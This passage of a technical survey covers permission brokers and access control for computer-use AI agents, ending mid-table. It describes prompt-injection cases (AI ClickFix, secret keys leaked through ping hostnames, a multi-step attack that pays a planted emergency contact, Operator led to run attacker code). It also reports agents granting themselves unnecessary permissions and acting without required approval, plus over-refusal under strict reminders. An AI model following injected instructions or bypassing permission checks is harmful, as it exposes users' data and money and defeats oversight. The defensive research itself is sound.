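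Many researchers want to spare users the work of writing permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems. In six, the user writes the policy in ordinary language, and in another five, a model predicts it from the user's request or other context. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts a user's decisions from earlier ones. Michael and Roesner object to systems that assume one decision will hold in all later circumstances. They found only six proposals that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

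A model that infers grants is safest if it does so before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. Sharma and Grossman describe Conseca, a system in which a separate model writes a policy for each request using only trusted material, such as the user's intention. Ana's e-mail therefore could not influence the policy. But the policy could miss a legitimate need that appears only in the e-mail. If the user mentioned one figure and Ana asks for two, the agent could be refused access to the second.

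### What AC4A does after a refusal

Suppose the agent holds permission to read cell C14 and asks for C13, which contains last year's figure. AC4A refuses, and one of four settings determines what happens next:

| Setting | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent tells the user which access it lacks, and the user can add the permission | User |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to manage without C13, or asks how to proceed | User, if the agent asks |
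| Infer | A model drafts the missing permission and waits for the user's approval | User, on a model's proposal |
| YOLO ("you only live once") | A model drafts the permission, AC4A activates it at once, and the agent tries again until it succeeds | Model |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure settings if the user writes the permissions by hand. Infer and YOLO are more convenient, but a prompt injection could manipulate the model that drafts the permissions. They say YOLO provides no security apart from the log it leaves. They would use it only where a later audit is enough, or in experiments that measure how often an agent could have continued without the user.

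YOLO would be insecure even if nobody manipulated the model, because it bases permissions on the same requests they are supposed to limit. If the agent tries to open the password manager by mistake, AC4A blocks the first attempt, the model infers that the agent needs access, and the second attempt succeeds.

With Infer, the user still decides, but on access that a model proposes. The model might propose access to the whole spreadsheet when the agent needs one more cell, and the user has to notice that this is too broad. AC4A already identifies the missing permissions by subtraction, without a model, and shows them to the user on its dashboard. A desktop broker could build its prompt from the same result, so that the user does not have to rely on the agent's account of what it needs.

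### When choosing is also granting

With a permission prompt, the user judges a choice that a program has already made. Some systems avoid the prompt by letting the user make the choice and treating it as the grant. In a powerbox, a program requests a file without naming one. The user picks a file in a trusted chooser that runs outside the program, and the program receives access to that file alone. The user would have to pick a file anyway, so granting access takes no extra step. The ScreenCast portal's dialogue works much the same way for windows.

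*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner et al., 2012) extended this idea to other resources. The operating system supplies trusted controls, such as a camera button, that a program can place in its own window. Pressing the button operates the camera and gives the program access to it. The system must confirm that a person pressed the button and that the program had not hidden or disguised it. The Paste window in EROS served the same purpose for the clipboard.

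These methods rely on a person's choice of a file to show that they want the program to have it. An agent's choice doesn't reliably show this, because it may reflect the user's request, the agent's misunderstanding, or a sentence in Ana's e-mail. If the system still treats the choice as a grant, the agent can give itself access to anything the chooser lists. If the system asks the user to confirm the choice, the user is again answering prompts about someone else's decision.

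The user could choose some of the grants before the agent starts. A broker might offer a key combination that marks whatever is under the pointer, and the user could mark C14 and Ana's message while giving the instruction. The broker would turn each mark into an observe grant and ignore the same keys if the agent sent them. This works only for things the user can already find, and in a task this small, finding the cell is a fair part of the agent's work.

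### Counting the prompts

The number of prompts depends on how much each approval covers. The spreadsheet and e-mail task needs at least six operations: read the cell, read the message, activate Reply, read the new draft, set its text, and read it again to check the result. The agent works in two applications and three windows, because the reply opens in its own window.

| Each approval covers | Prompts | What else the approvals allow |
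|---|---|---|
| One action | 6 | Nothing |
| One window | 3 | Reading the whole spreadsheet and other messages; Delete in the mailbox; Send in the reply |
| One application | 2 | The same, plus any other windows of the two programs |
| One task, with a list of narrow grants | 1 | Nothing outside the list |

Approval per window halves the number of prompts, but it also lets the agent send the reply, which the user wanted to prevent. The approach in the last row avoids this by putting several narrow grants in one prompt. The user would approve all five grants at the start, including the two that apply only once the reply window opens. That prompt takes longer to read, and someone or something has to draw up the list of grants.

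Six prompts might be tolerable, but longer tasks could require hundreds. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, approving the roughly 318 tool calls that Steel counts per task in OSWorld 2.0 would take about 42 minutes.

### How people answer repeated prompts

People also become less careful as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running commands or changing files, and that users eventually stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. This does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

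A test with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. Hyrax, a blog that relays Anthropic's results, reports that people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic reviewer stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was arguing for its automatic reviewer. The blog also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. People may examine a plan for a whole task more closely than its individual steps, but they can also reject a plan because it is poor work rather than because it is dangerous.

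Some users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. A desktop prompt that asked the user to approve "click at (900, 240)" would be just as uninformative. Because the reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, they do not show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

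*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. Some of the rise may reflect justified trust. Reviewing code is also slower than answering a prompt.

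Yan's study is closer to ordinary desktop work. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of e-mail, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and private information.

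| | Approve every action | Model review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because most of those rules left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because a participant approved them at the prompt. The second group's results also suggest that the weak step was the person's answer. The model had flagged all seven unrequested actions, and participants still approved almost half of them. People in all three groups still reported a strong sense of control.

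The participants had no real money or private data at stake, and some may have welcomed an action they had not requested. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan also recruited extra people only for the group with its own rules, so the assignment was not fully random. That group did worse than model review, but the difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

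Better prompts might help. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may approve out of fatigue. They also want systems to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. A user who rejects the agent's draft may want different wording, but one who rejects Send probably does not want the agent to try again.

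Surapani and colleagues recommend that a prompt show the operation, its target, the values the agent supplied and the material that influenced the request. In the example, a prompt for C13 could show that the agent asked for the cell after reading Ana's message. The user should be able to accept, narrow or refuse the request. Surapani and colleagues would reserve prompts for decisions that matter, because users who see too many approve them mechanically.

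### Agents that answer the dialogue themselves

An agent that can click anywhere on the screen can also grant permissions by clicking Allow. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested what four models do when a permission dialogue interrupts a task on an Android phone. The researchers used 67 tasks in five applications and showed the dialogue at the agent's third step. Each model ran each task with four different dialogues, for a total of 1,072 trials. One dialogue requested a permission the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm clock. The other three requested unnecessary permissions, such as microphone access so that the user could stop the alarm by voice. Three outside experts checked the classification and disputed one item that the researchers had counted as necessary.

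The researchers also tried adding a reminder to the model's instructions. The short version told the agent to ask itself whether the task required the permission. The longer one set out four steps and told it to deny anything not strictly necessary. The first figure in each cell is the share of necessary permissions the agent granted, and the second is the share of unnecessary ones:

| Model | No reminder | Short reminder | Four steps |
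|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% / 69.2% | 94.0% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% / 56.1% | 92.6% / 18.2% | 52.9% / 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% / 26.8% | 68.2% / 15.7% | 27.9% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% / 25.6% | 34.9% / 2.6% | 16.2% / 0.0% |

The longer reminder almost eliminated unnecessary grants, but it also led the agents to refuse most of the permissions their tasks needed. In smaller tests, some combinations of model and instructions handled both necessary and unnecessary permissions well, but no method worked for every model.

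Further experiments varied one detail at a time. During a calendar task, the agents granted a permission in 26 of 32 trials when the dialogue named the calendar as the requester, and in none of 32 when it named a music player. In another dialogue, the calendar asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists, an odd reason for a calendar. The agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. Their decisions seem to have depended more on whether the requester matched the current task than on the stated reason.

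All the dialogues were artificial, and nobody tried to deceive the agents, so the results do not show how the agents would respond to an attack. The researchers suggest separating the agent that performs the task from whatever approves permissions, but they did not test such a system. On a desktop, this separation would have to cover the portals' prompts as well as the broker's.

### Showing an agent how much power a tool has

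An agent also influences what it receives by choosing what to request. To write a reply, it could ask to set the text of one field or to send keys to the whole mail window. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose less powerful tools if they can see how much power each one has. Three of the four had also proposed the leases with visible prices.

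The experiment tested eight models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful. Any of the six could complete the task. An ordinary tool failed the first time the agent called it and worked the second time, so the agent never needed a powerful tool. Some runs added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Others added an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, and some added both.

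The largest improvement came from Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one task, the unaided model switched to a powerful tool after an ordinary one failed once. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool and succeeded.

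The labels seem to work because of their content. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant notes about response times, no model became significantly more cautious. With labels and the instruction together, seven of the eight models finished a larger share of tasks without a powerful tool. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which often responded to labels by calling tools that did not exist. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with both.

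A desktop broker could label the grants an agent may request in the same way, marking "set the text of this field" as low-privilege and "send keys to this window" as high-privilege. Fewer excessive requests might then reach the user. However, the tests used simulated tools, and even with both aids, many models used powerful tools in a large share of tasks. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels alongside enforcement, not instead of it.

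### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask users to approve

Michael and Roesner tried five products in May and June 2026. Claude Cowork and Codex run on the user's desktop, and ChatGPT's agent mode operates a browser on a remote computer. The other two are chatbots connected to the user's accounts.

| Product | What the user can approve | Limits they found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | Each tool: always allow, block, or require approval | Sometimes approved an action itself under "Needs approval" |
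| Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Individual requests, such as reading or deleting files in a folder | No way within the app to withdraw file access from a session |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Each action that requires permission | No way to approve actions in advance |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent mode | No permissions for the remote browser | Opened Gmail without the approval that ChatGPT otherwise required |
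| OpenAI's Codex | Individual actions, or review by a model for the whole session | No way to choose model review for some tools only |

These permissions apply to tools, folders, actions and sessions. None grants access to just one interface control in one window. The browser agent, which works most like a desktop agent, offered the user the least control.

The Claude chatbot's exception involved a task much like the running example. With the setting on "Needs approval", it created an e-mail draft without asking, then explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. That inference was reasonable, since the user had asked for the draft, but the user could switch this behaviour off only by withdrawing the tool altogether. Claude Cowork did not carry file permissions over to new sessions, but a reopened session kept its permissions.

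Both companies change these products often. Anthropic has since made automatic review the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, so a model now makes many of the decisions that users previously made at a prompt. According to Hyrax, enterprise customers and API users still have to choose this mode themselves.

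## Can the agent reach the same effect by another route?

Even a well-chosen grant controls only one way of acting, while the user usually cares about the result. In the spreadsheet and e-mail example, the user wants the reply to stay unsent, and the broker blocks the Send button. But the same message can still reach Ana if a shell command passes the text to a command-line mail program, a script makes the open mail program send it, or a program that holds the user's login token calls the mail provider's API.

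None of the five grants for this task allows these other routes. But many agents that operate a desktop also have a shell or MCP servers, and the broker might not check what the agent does through those.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) calls two actions *a* and *a*′ effect-equivalent if

Effects(*a*) = Effects(*a*′)

and argues that a check must cover the whole class of equivalent actions, not one tool's name. For example, an agent could leak the same data through e-mail, a browser, a shell or another agent.

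Tests of coding agents show that closing a single route can achieve little. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, determined which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, three coding agents could bring about in different modes. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the agent's file-editing tool but leaves it a shell, and the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell as well, and the number of reachable outcomes fell from 552 to 76. These figures don't measure how often an agent would bring about the outcomes.

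In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked six coding harnesses, all running the same model. When they restricted the agents to a list of approved commands, the attacks' success rate fell from 98.1% to 50.0%, and the agents still did nearly all of their legitimate work. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because a permitted program could do what the list was meant to prevent.

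### A broker that shares the agent's account

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges agents' defences by three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access. Programs must not be able to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and someone must be able to verify that it works.

A broker fails the first two criteria if the agent can run programs under the broker's user account. Those programs can normally connect to the display and the accessibility bus as the broker does, and to the input devices if the account may use them. The broker can then refuse only the requests that the agent chooses to send through it. The agent's programs may also be able to change the broker's list of grants or shut the broker down. Such a broker is advisory and cannot confine an uncooperative agent, though it can still prevent mistakes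 by a cooperative one.

The problem comes from programs the harness runs for the model, including shell commands, scripts the model wrote and macros inside documents. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks applied to individual tools instead of the whole process, so the agent could write a file through the shell after the file tool had refused.

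Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found a related weakness in OpenClaw and three similar assistants, which work with a user's files and online accounts. All four process incoming text and control access to files at the same privilege level. An attacker who takes over the part that reads incoming messages therefore faces no further barrier to the part that controls access to files.

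### What has to be closed

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate for agents' actions and lists the kinds of effect that must pass through it, including changes to files, shell commands, network calls and stored memory. If one route to an effect stays outside the gate, the guarantee no longer holds for that route. For a desktop agent, the conditions would look roughly like this:

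| Route | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Display, accessibility bus and input devices | Only the broker can connect to them |
| Programs the agent starts | They run under another account or in a sandbox, as does anything they start in turn |
| Files | The agent cannot alter the broker, its grants or files that unconfined programs will later execute |
| Network | Traffic leaves only through a checkpoint that the agent cannot reconfigure |
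| Online accounts | Login tokens stay out of the agent's reach, and every API call passes the same check |
| Other programs and agents | They do nothing for the agent that the broker would refuse |

Where a grant is enforced matters as much as what it lists. Many frameworks put a wrapper around each tool to check calls before passing them on. According to *Stop Means Stop* (2026), if a developer forgets one wrapper, that tool runs unchecked. The operating system can instead block every network connection from the agent's process except those that go through the gate, so a tool without a wrapper is refused a connection. This covers only network connections. Files, messages between programs and shared memory each need their own barrier.

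### A protocol for several interfaces

Even with these barriers in place, a user may want the agent to have several legitimate routes, since some tasks are easier through an API than through a window. The broker then has to apply the same rule to each of them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, published a protocol for this in October. It covers graphical interfaces, command lines, APIs, scripts and MCP servers. For sending a message, it would work as follows:

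1. **Inventory.** Whoever sets up the system starts from the sink, the point where an effect becomes lasting, such as the service that accepts outgoing mail. They work backwards to every button, command and function that can reach it, and record each one as a route.
2. **Coverage check.** A program draws the routes as a graph and checks that each of them crosses an enforcement point on its way to the sink.
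3. **Translation.** When the agent requests an action, a translator written for that route turns it into a common description of the effect. This has ten fields, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and the purpose. The translator rejects a request that leaves any of them out.
4. **Ticket.** The broker compares the effect with the agent's grant and with what the agent has done before. If both checks pass, it issues a ticket for this effect on this route, and records the current state of the resource.
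5. **Commit.** Just before the effect takes place, the broker translates the action again and compares everything with the ticket. It refuses if the grant has expired, the resource has changed or the agent has done something else in the meantime. Each ticket works once.
6. **Receipt.** The sink returns a record of what it did. The protocol reports success only if this record matches the ticket.

The coverage check in step 2 has a simple mathematical form. Let *C* be the set of enforcement points. For every listed route *r*, which leads from an entry *u* to a sink *d*, the check requires

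*π* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ for every path *π* from *u* to *d* in the graph of *r*.

Equivalently, if someone deletes the enforcement points from the graph, no entry can reach its sink.

The broker makes the same decision for two routes with the same effect, but the agent cannot use a ticket for one route on the other. This is because a command-line program might fill in a default that the window leaves blank, such as a copy to a second address. If the agent presents a window ticket on the command line, the broker cancels the ticket and sends nothing. The agent then has to apply for a new ticket, and the broker examines the request as the command line would carry it out.

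The agent's history matters because two permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. If the agent reads a confidential document in a window and then sends its contents to an outsider through an MCP server, the broker treats the sending as a disclosure and blocks it unless the grant allows disclosure as well as sending.

If the receipt is missing, the outcome is called indeterminate, as distinct from success or refusal. The message may have been sent even though the receipt was lost, so an agent that tried another route could send it twice. To prevent this, all tickets for the same request share an identifier, which the sink accepts only once.

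### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang built a reference model with 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document, sending a message or cancelling a calendar event. Each can happen through all five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios in each of two versions of the model, one with direct calls and one that passed requests through a queue. This produced 3,464 traces:

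| Scenario | Traces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted effect | 960 | Committed |
| Forbidden effect | 960 | Denied |
| Forbidden effect tried through a different interface | 768 | Denied |
| Permitted effect, but with a ticket for another route | 192 | Committed after renewed preparation |
| Resource changed after the ticket was issued | 192 | Denied |
| Interface missing from the inventory | 192 | Denied |
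| Confidential reading followed by sending to an outsider | 200 | Sending denied |

The tests produced 960 commits, 2,312 denials and 192 commits after renewed preparation, all as intended. In another 168 tests, Zhu and Wang altered tickets, replayed them or withheld receipts, and the results were again as intended.

The paper also reports how simpler rules would have done on the same 1,732 scenarios. A guard on the graphical interface alone would have been right in 576, and 480 of those were requests it should have allowed anyway. A shared policy for all the interfaces would have been right in 1,440, but would have missed the switched tickets, the changed resources and the combinations of reading and sending.

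These tests ran a reference model on cases that its designers wrote, with no live agent or real desktop. The perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules. The requests were structured records with every field labelled, so the translators never had to determine which button a click would reach or what a free-form shell command would do. Zhu and Wang wrote adapters for the request formats of two existing agent systems, but did not run the protocol inside either. They have not released the code or traces, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

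The guarantees also cover only declared routes. Zhu and Wang introduced 24 faults into the inventory, such as a deleted route or an added path around the enforcement point. The coverage check caught them all, but each was visible in the inventory or its graph. Likewise, the requests denied for a missing interface had reached the broker. If a program can contact the mail server without going through the broker, and nobody has listed that route, the check still passes and the message is sent.

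### Can the inventory ever be complete?

Write *A* for the routes that actually lead to a protected effect and *I* for those in the inventory. The coverage check establishes that every route in *I* crosses an enforcement point. Confining the agent also requires

*A* ⊆ *I*,

which Zhu and Wang list as an assumption.

Finding an unlisted route proves that the inventory is incomplete, but a tester who finds none may have missed one. The broker's log can't prove that the inventory is complete either. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out that if an effect can occur through an unobserved path, records of the normal paths look the same whether the run was safe or the agent used the other path. Chen and colleagues accept the same limit for their 599 outcomes. A route they overlooked could make more outcomes reachable, so their counts are minimums.

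On a general desktop, *A* also keeps changing. A plug-in can add a new way to send mail, and an update can add a menu command or a scripting interface. Under the protocol, each change requires a new version of the inventory and invalidates all outstanding tickets. An administrator who gives every employee the same few applications might manage this, but someone who installs browser extensions at home will not. Most of the information would have to come from the developers of those extensions.

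Scripts are harder still, because a shell is one entry in an inventory but can run any program, including one the agent has just written. No general method can determine in advance everything an arbitrary program will do. Zhu and Wang instead recommend replacing the shell with a fixed set of operations whose effects are known, or leaving it out of the system they protect. The second option simplifies the proof, but the user is safe only if the agent has no shell.

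A more modest demand is that developers disclose what their checks cover. *Metis* (Yu, 2026), which describes a system for running software agents, argues that a permission gate must report which paths it controls, because tools with different checks can produce equivalent effects. With that report, a user could at least see that a product checks clicks but not shell commands.

### Making the question finite

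The best way to handle the problem of completeness is to run the agent in a virtual machine or strict sandbox and control the few places where its actions can reach outside, rather than list everything it might do. The agent may then run any script inside, and the inventory needs to cover only those openings.

*Permission Denied* (2026) applies this approach to coding agents. It uses Linux controls to limit the network, files and privileges available to the agent's process, and every program the agent starts inherits these limits. Before each run, probes check that the limits are active, and the run does not start if any is missing. *Kairos* (2026) instead places a monitor on the host to examine everything that enters or leaves the agent's environment. The monitor can hold an action while evaluating it, and can let the agent edit a private copy of a file before the real one changes.

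Blocking a route entirely also blocks legitimate work that depends on it. When Zhu and colleagues cut off network access in their six coding harnesses, the attacks' success rate fell from 57.1% to 0.8%, far lower than with the list of approved commands, which was tested on a different set of tasks. But the share of legitimate requirements that the agents met also fell, from 90.9% to 66.4%, almost entirely because some tasks needed the network.

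The e-mail task can avoid most of this burden because the agent itself doesn't need to contact the mail server. As in the Qubes arrangement that keeps the agent and the mail account apart, the agent could run in a virtual machine without the user's mail login and use the mail program only through a few operations. It would connect only to the broker, which would also relay its requests to the model. Someone would then have to examine what each operation can lead to, instead of every program on the desktop. They couldn't rely on the operation's name alone. For example, if the user had installed a plug-in that sends saved drafts automatically, an agent with permission to save a draft could also send it.

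## What harm is possible without exceeding any grant?

A plug-in that sends saved drafts causes harm because the broker does not account for everything that saving a draft can do. But an agent can also cause harm when the broker closes every other route, identifies every control correctly and refuses whatever the grants do not cover. The agent can put false content into a permitted action, or combine permitted actions into one that the user would have refused. It may also have permission to operate an application, such as a terminal, that can do almost anything.

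### A false figure in a permitted draft

In the spreadsheet and e-mail task, the agent may set the text of the reply to Ana, up to 2,000 characters at a time. The grant limits the length of the text but not its meaning. If cell C14 contains £1.2 million, the agent can write £12 million, or accept a price the user never agreed to.

Narrow grants prevent some errors. An agent that can see only cell C14 cannot copy last year's figure from the cell above. But the model still generates the text, and permission to write in a text field cannot be limited to true statements.

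*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi et al., 2025) gave an early description of this problem. The team, from Microsoft, tested OpenAI's browser agent Operator and several internal agents. One of the paper's seven classes of risk is content harms. An agent may repeat misinformation from a forum, or infer someone's medical history by combining search results, open files and whatever else is on the screen. It can do both with access that the user meant it to have.

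A broker can check content that has a simple form. If the reply needs one number, the broker can insert the value of C14 itself and let the agent write only the words around it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that applies a similar check to web requests. If the agent's plan permits a price of $40 in a certain field, COBRA blocks a request with $80 there.

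This works only if the request contains the value. Some shops' checkout requests list the items but not the total, so COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where it may confuse the shop's price with one in an advertisement. Free text is even harder to check, since two comments sent to the same address may differ only in that one is offensive.

### Two permissions that add up to a disclosure

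Suppose an agent is allowed to read a column of salaries for one part of its task and to message Ben for another. It can send Ben the salaries without exceeding either grant, even though neither explicitly authorizes sharing them with him.

A broker that judges each request separately allows any sequence of requests that the agent's current grants cover. So if the grants cover both the reading and the sending, the broker allows the agent to do one after the other, and no choice of grants forbids only that sequence. Limits on time and number of uses rarely help, because the agent needs to do each thing only once. To prevent the sequence, the user has to withhold one of the permissions, or the broker has to take the agent's history into account, as Zhu and Wang's protocol does.

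Narrow grants reduce the number of possible disclosures. An agent that may read 20 items and write to 10 people can disclose one item to one person in 200 ways, and the grants do not record which of these the user intended. If the agent may read only item C14 and write only to Ana, only one such disclosure is possible, though the user may still not want it.

Attackers can also cause harm by combining requests that look harmless. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal, and attacked agents that used them. The agents mostly called tools instead of operating a desktop. In one attack, an e-mail added "update the emergency contact" to the user's to-do list, and a Slack message added a deposit payable to the emergency contact. A calendar note then asked the agent to work through the list. The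 agent made the attacker the emergency contact and paid them the deposit.

In these tests, agents resisted requests for harmful content fairly well but were more vulnerable to attacks that moved information over several steps, such as data theft. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent. *BraveGuard* (2026) also warns that individually plausible actions can combine into harm over several rounds of browsing, editing and running commands.

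### Terminals and signed-in browsers

An accessibility tree may show a terminal as a window with one text area. An agent that can type there and press Enter can run any command the user's account can run, so narrowing the grant from the window to the text area does not restrict the agent any further.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks, including one called AI ClickFix. In that attack, a web page contained instructions for a computer-use agent to click a button, then open a terminal and paste. Clicking the button secretly copied a command to the clipboard. Grants would stop this if the task needed no terminal. If the agent already had terminal access for its work, the broker would have to judge the pasted command.

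The tests of coding harnesses showed that a list of permitted commands leaves gaps. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. A code file contained hidden instructions for the agent to read secret keys and put them in the name of the computer to ping. When the user's machine looked up that name, it sent the keys to a server that the attacker controlled.

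Displaying text in a terminal can also cause harm. In another of the eleven attacks, a prompt injection led a command-line tool's model to produce control codes, which a terminal carries out instead of displaying. Such codes can change the clipboard or leak data.

A browser signed in to the user's accounts is nearly as powerful as a terminal. If the agent is allowed to type in the address bar, it can open any of those accounts, or send data to a stranger by including it in a web address. Limits on particular buttons help more in a browser than in a terminal, because a page normally has separate controls for separate operations.

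Zingrillo and colleagues measured how much the level of detail matters. They used 21 attacks from WASP, a test of prompt injection against browser agents on GitLab and Reddit. In one, the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injection is designed to make it add a deploy key, a credential that gives access to a project's code.

| What the permission names | Attacks through another site | Attacks on the same site | Attacks through the wording of permitted text |
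|---|---|---|---|
| The website | 5 of 5 blocked | 0 of 14 blocked | Not covered (2 attacks) |
| The operation on the website | 5 of 5 blocked | 14 of 14 blocked | Not covered (2 attacks) |

Zingrillo and colleagues checked web requests rather than clicks, but their result probably applies to grants too. Permission to use the GitLab window would resemble the first row, and permission to post one comment would resemble the second, but neither would control the comment's text.

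An agent can also reach the rest of the computer through its browser. Jones and colleagues planted a tip in a technical forum, and Operator followed it. The agent installed a web-based text editor as an application, which gave it access to local files. It then saved two files in a directory that controls which program opens each kind of document. These steps led to the attackers' code running inside the agent's container, though each one looked like ordinary browser use. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations.

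*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a shell command is usually easier to audit than a click but gives more direct power over files and networks. A desktop broker could therefore treat typing in a terminal as a separate verb that ordinary permission to set text never includes.

### Labels that follow the data

Grants control whether an agent may read the salaries. Information-flow control also restricts where the salaries may go afterwards. It attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before the result leaves.

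Write *S*(*y*) for the set of sources that may have influenced a text *y*. If a model writes *y* after reading *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the cautious rule is

*S*(*y*) = *S*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*x*ₙ).

Let *R*(*s*) be the set of people who may receive information from source *s*. The broker lets *y* go to a person *d* only if *d* ∈ *R*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*(*y*). Suppose Ana may receive the contents of C14 but Ben may not. The broker then lets a draft based on C14 go to Ana but stops the agent from sending it to Ben, even if the agent holds a grant to write to him.

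On a desktop, the broker could attach the initial labels, because every permitted observation passes through it. Keeping them attached is harder, because a saved draft outlasts the session, so the mail program or the file system would have to store the label with the draft.

The cautious rule also blocks too much. If the agent has seen a line of the private chat, every later draft carries the chat's label, whether or not the draft uses anything from it. Ana may not receive information from the chat, so the broker blocks the reply. After a long session, everything the agent writes carries nearly every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and says nobody yet has a reliable way to trace which inputs a language model's output depends on. One proposal is to remove an input, run the model again and see whether its action changes. Another is to measure how much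 information about each input the output contains.

Systems that use labels therefore need exceptions. Declassification releases a specific secret, such as the figure in C14, to a specific person. Endorsement lets the agent trust specific material from a stranger for a stated purpose. Someone has to authorise each exception, and users approve many bad requests when asked repeatedly.

Labels can also record whether a stranger may have influenced a value, which would support the kind of check AgentCap makes on a payment's recipient. But they can't reveal the false figure in the draft, because the agent would have read the same cell whether it wrote £1.2 million or £12 million.

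### A planner that never sees the screen

Another approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *Camels can use computers too*, divide the agent into a planner and a perception model:

1. The planner receives the user's request but never sees the screen. It writes a complete program, with branches for the situations it expects.
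2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When it needs something from the screen, such as the position of the Reply button, it asks the perception model.
3. Before acting, the program checks its assumptions. It might ask for a description of the screen and have a separate model call decide whether the description matches "a reply window is open".
4. The interpreter follows the branch for that answer. The perception model can answer questions but cannot add a step.

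This gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning it carries out only actions in the original program. If Ana's e-mail contains a request for a password, the agent cannot respond by opening the password manager unless the planner already included that step.

Because the planner cannot see the screen, its programs have to handle pop-ups, missing windows and failed clicks. They averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches in a simpler test where agents only called tools.

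Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld. They first ran three agents without the separation, allowing each at most 15 steps per task, and then checked how many of the completed tasks the separated versions could still do:

| Model that sees the screen | Tasks completed without separation | Still completed in one attempt | Still completed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
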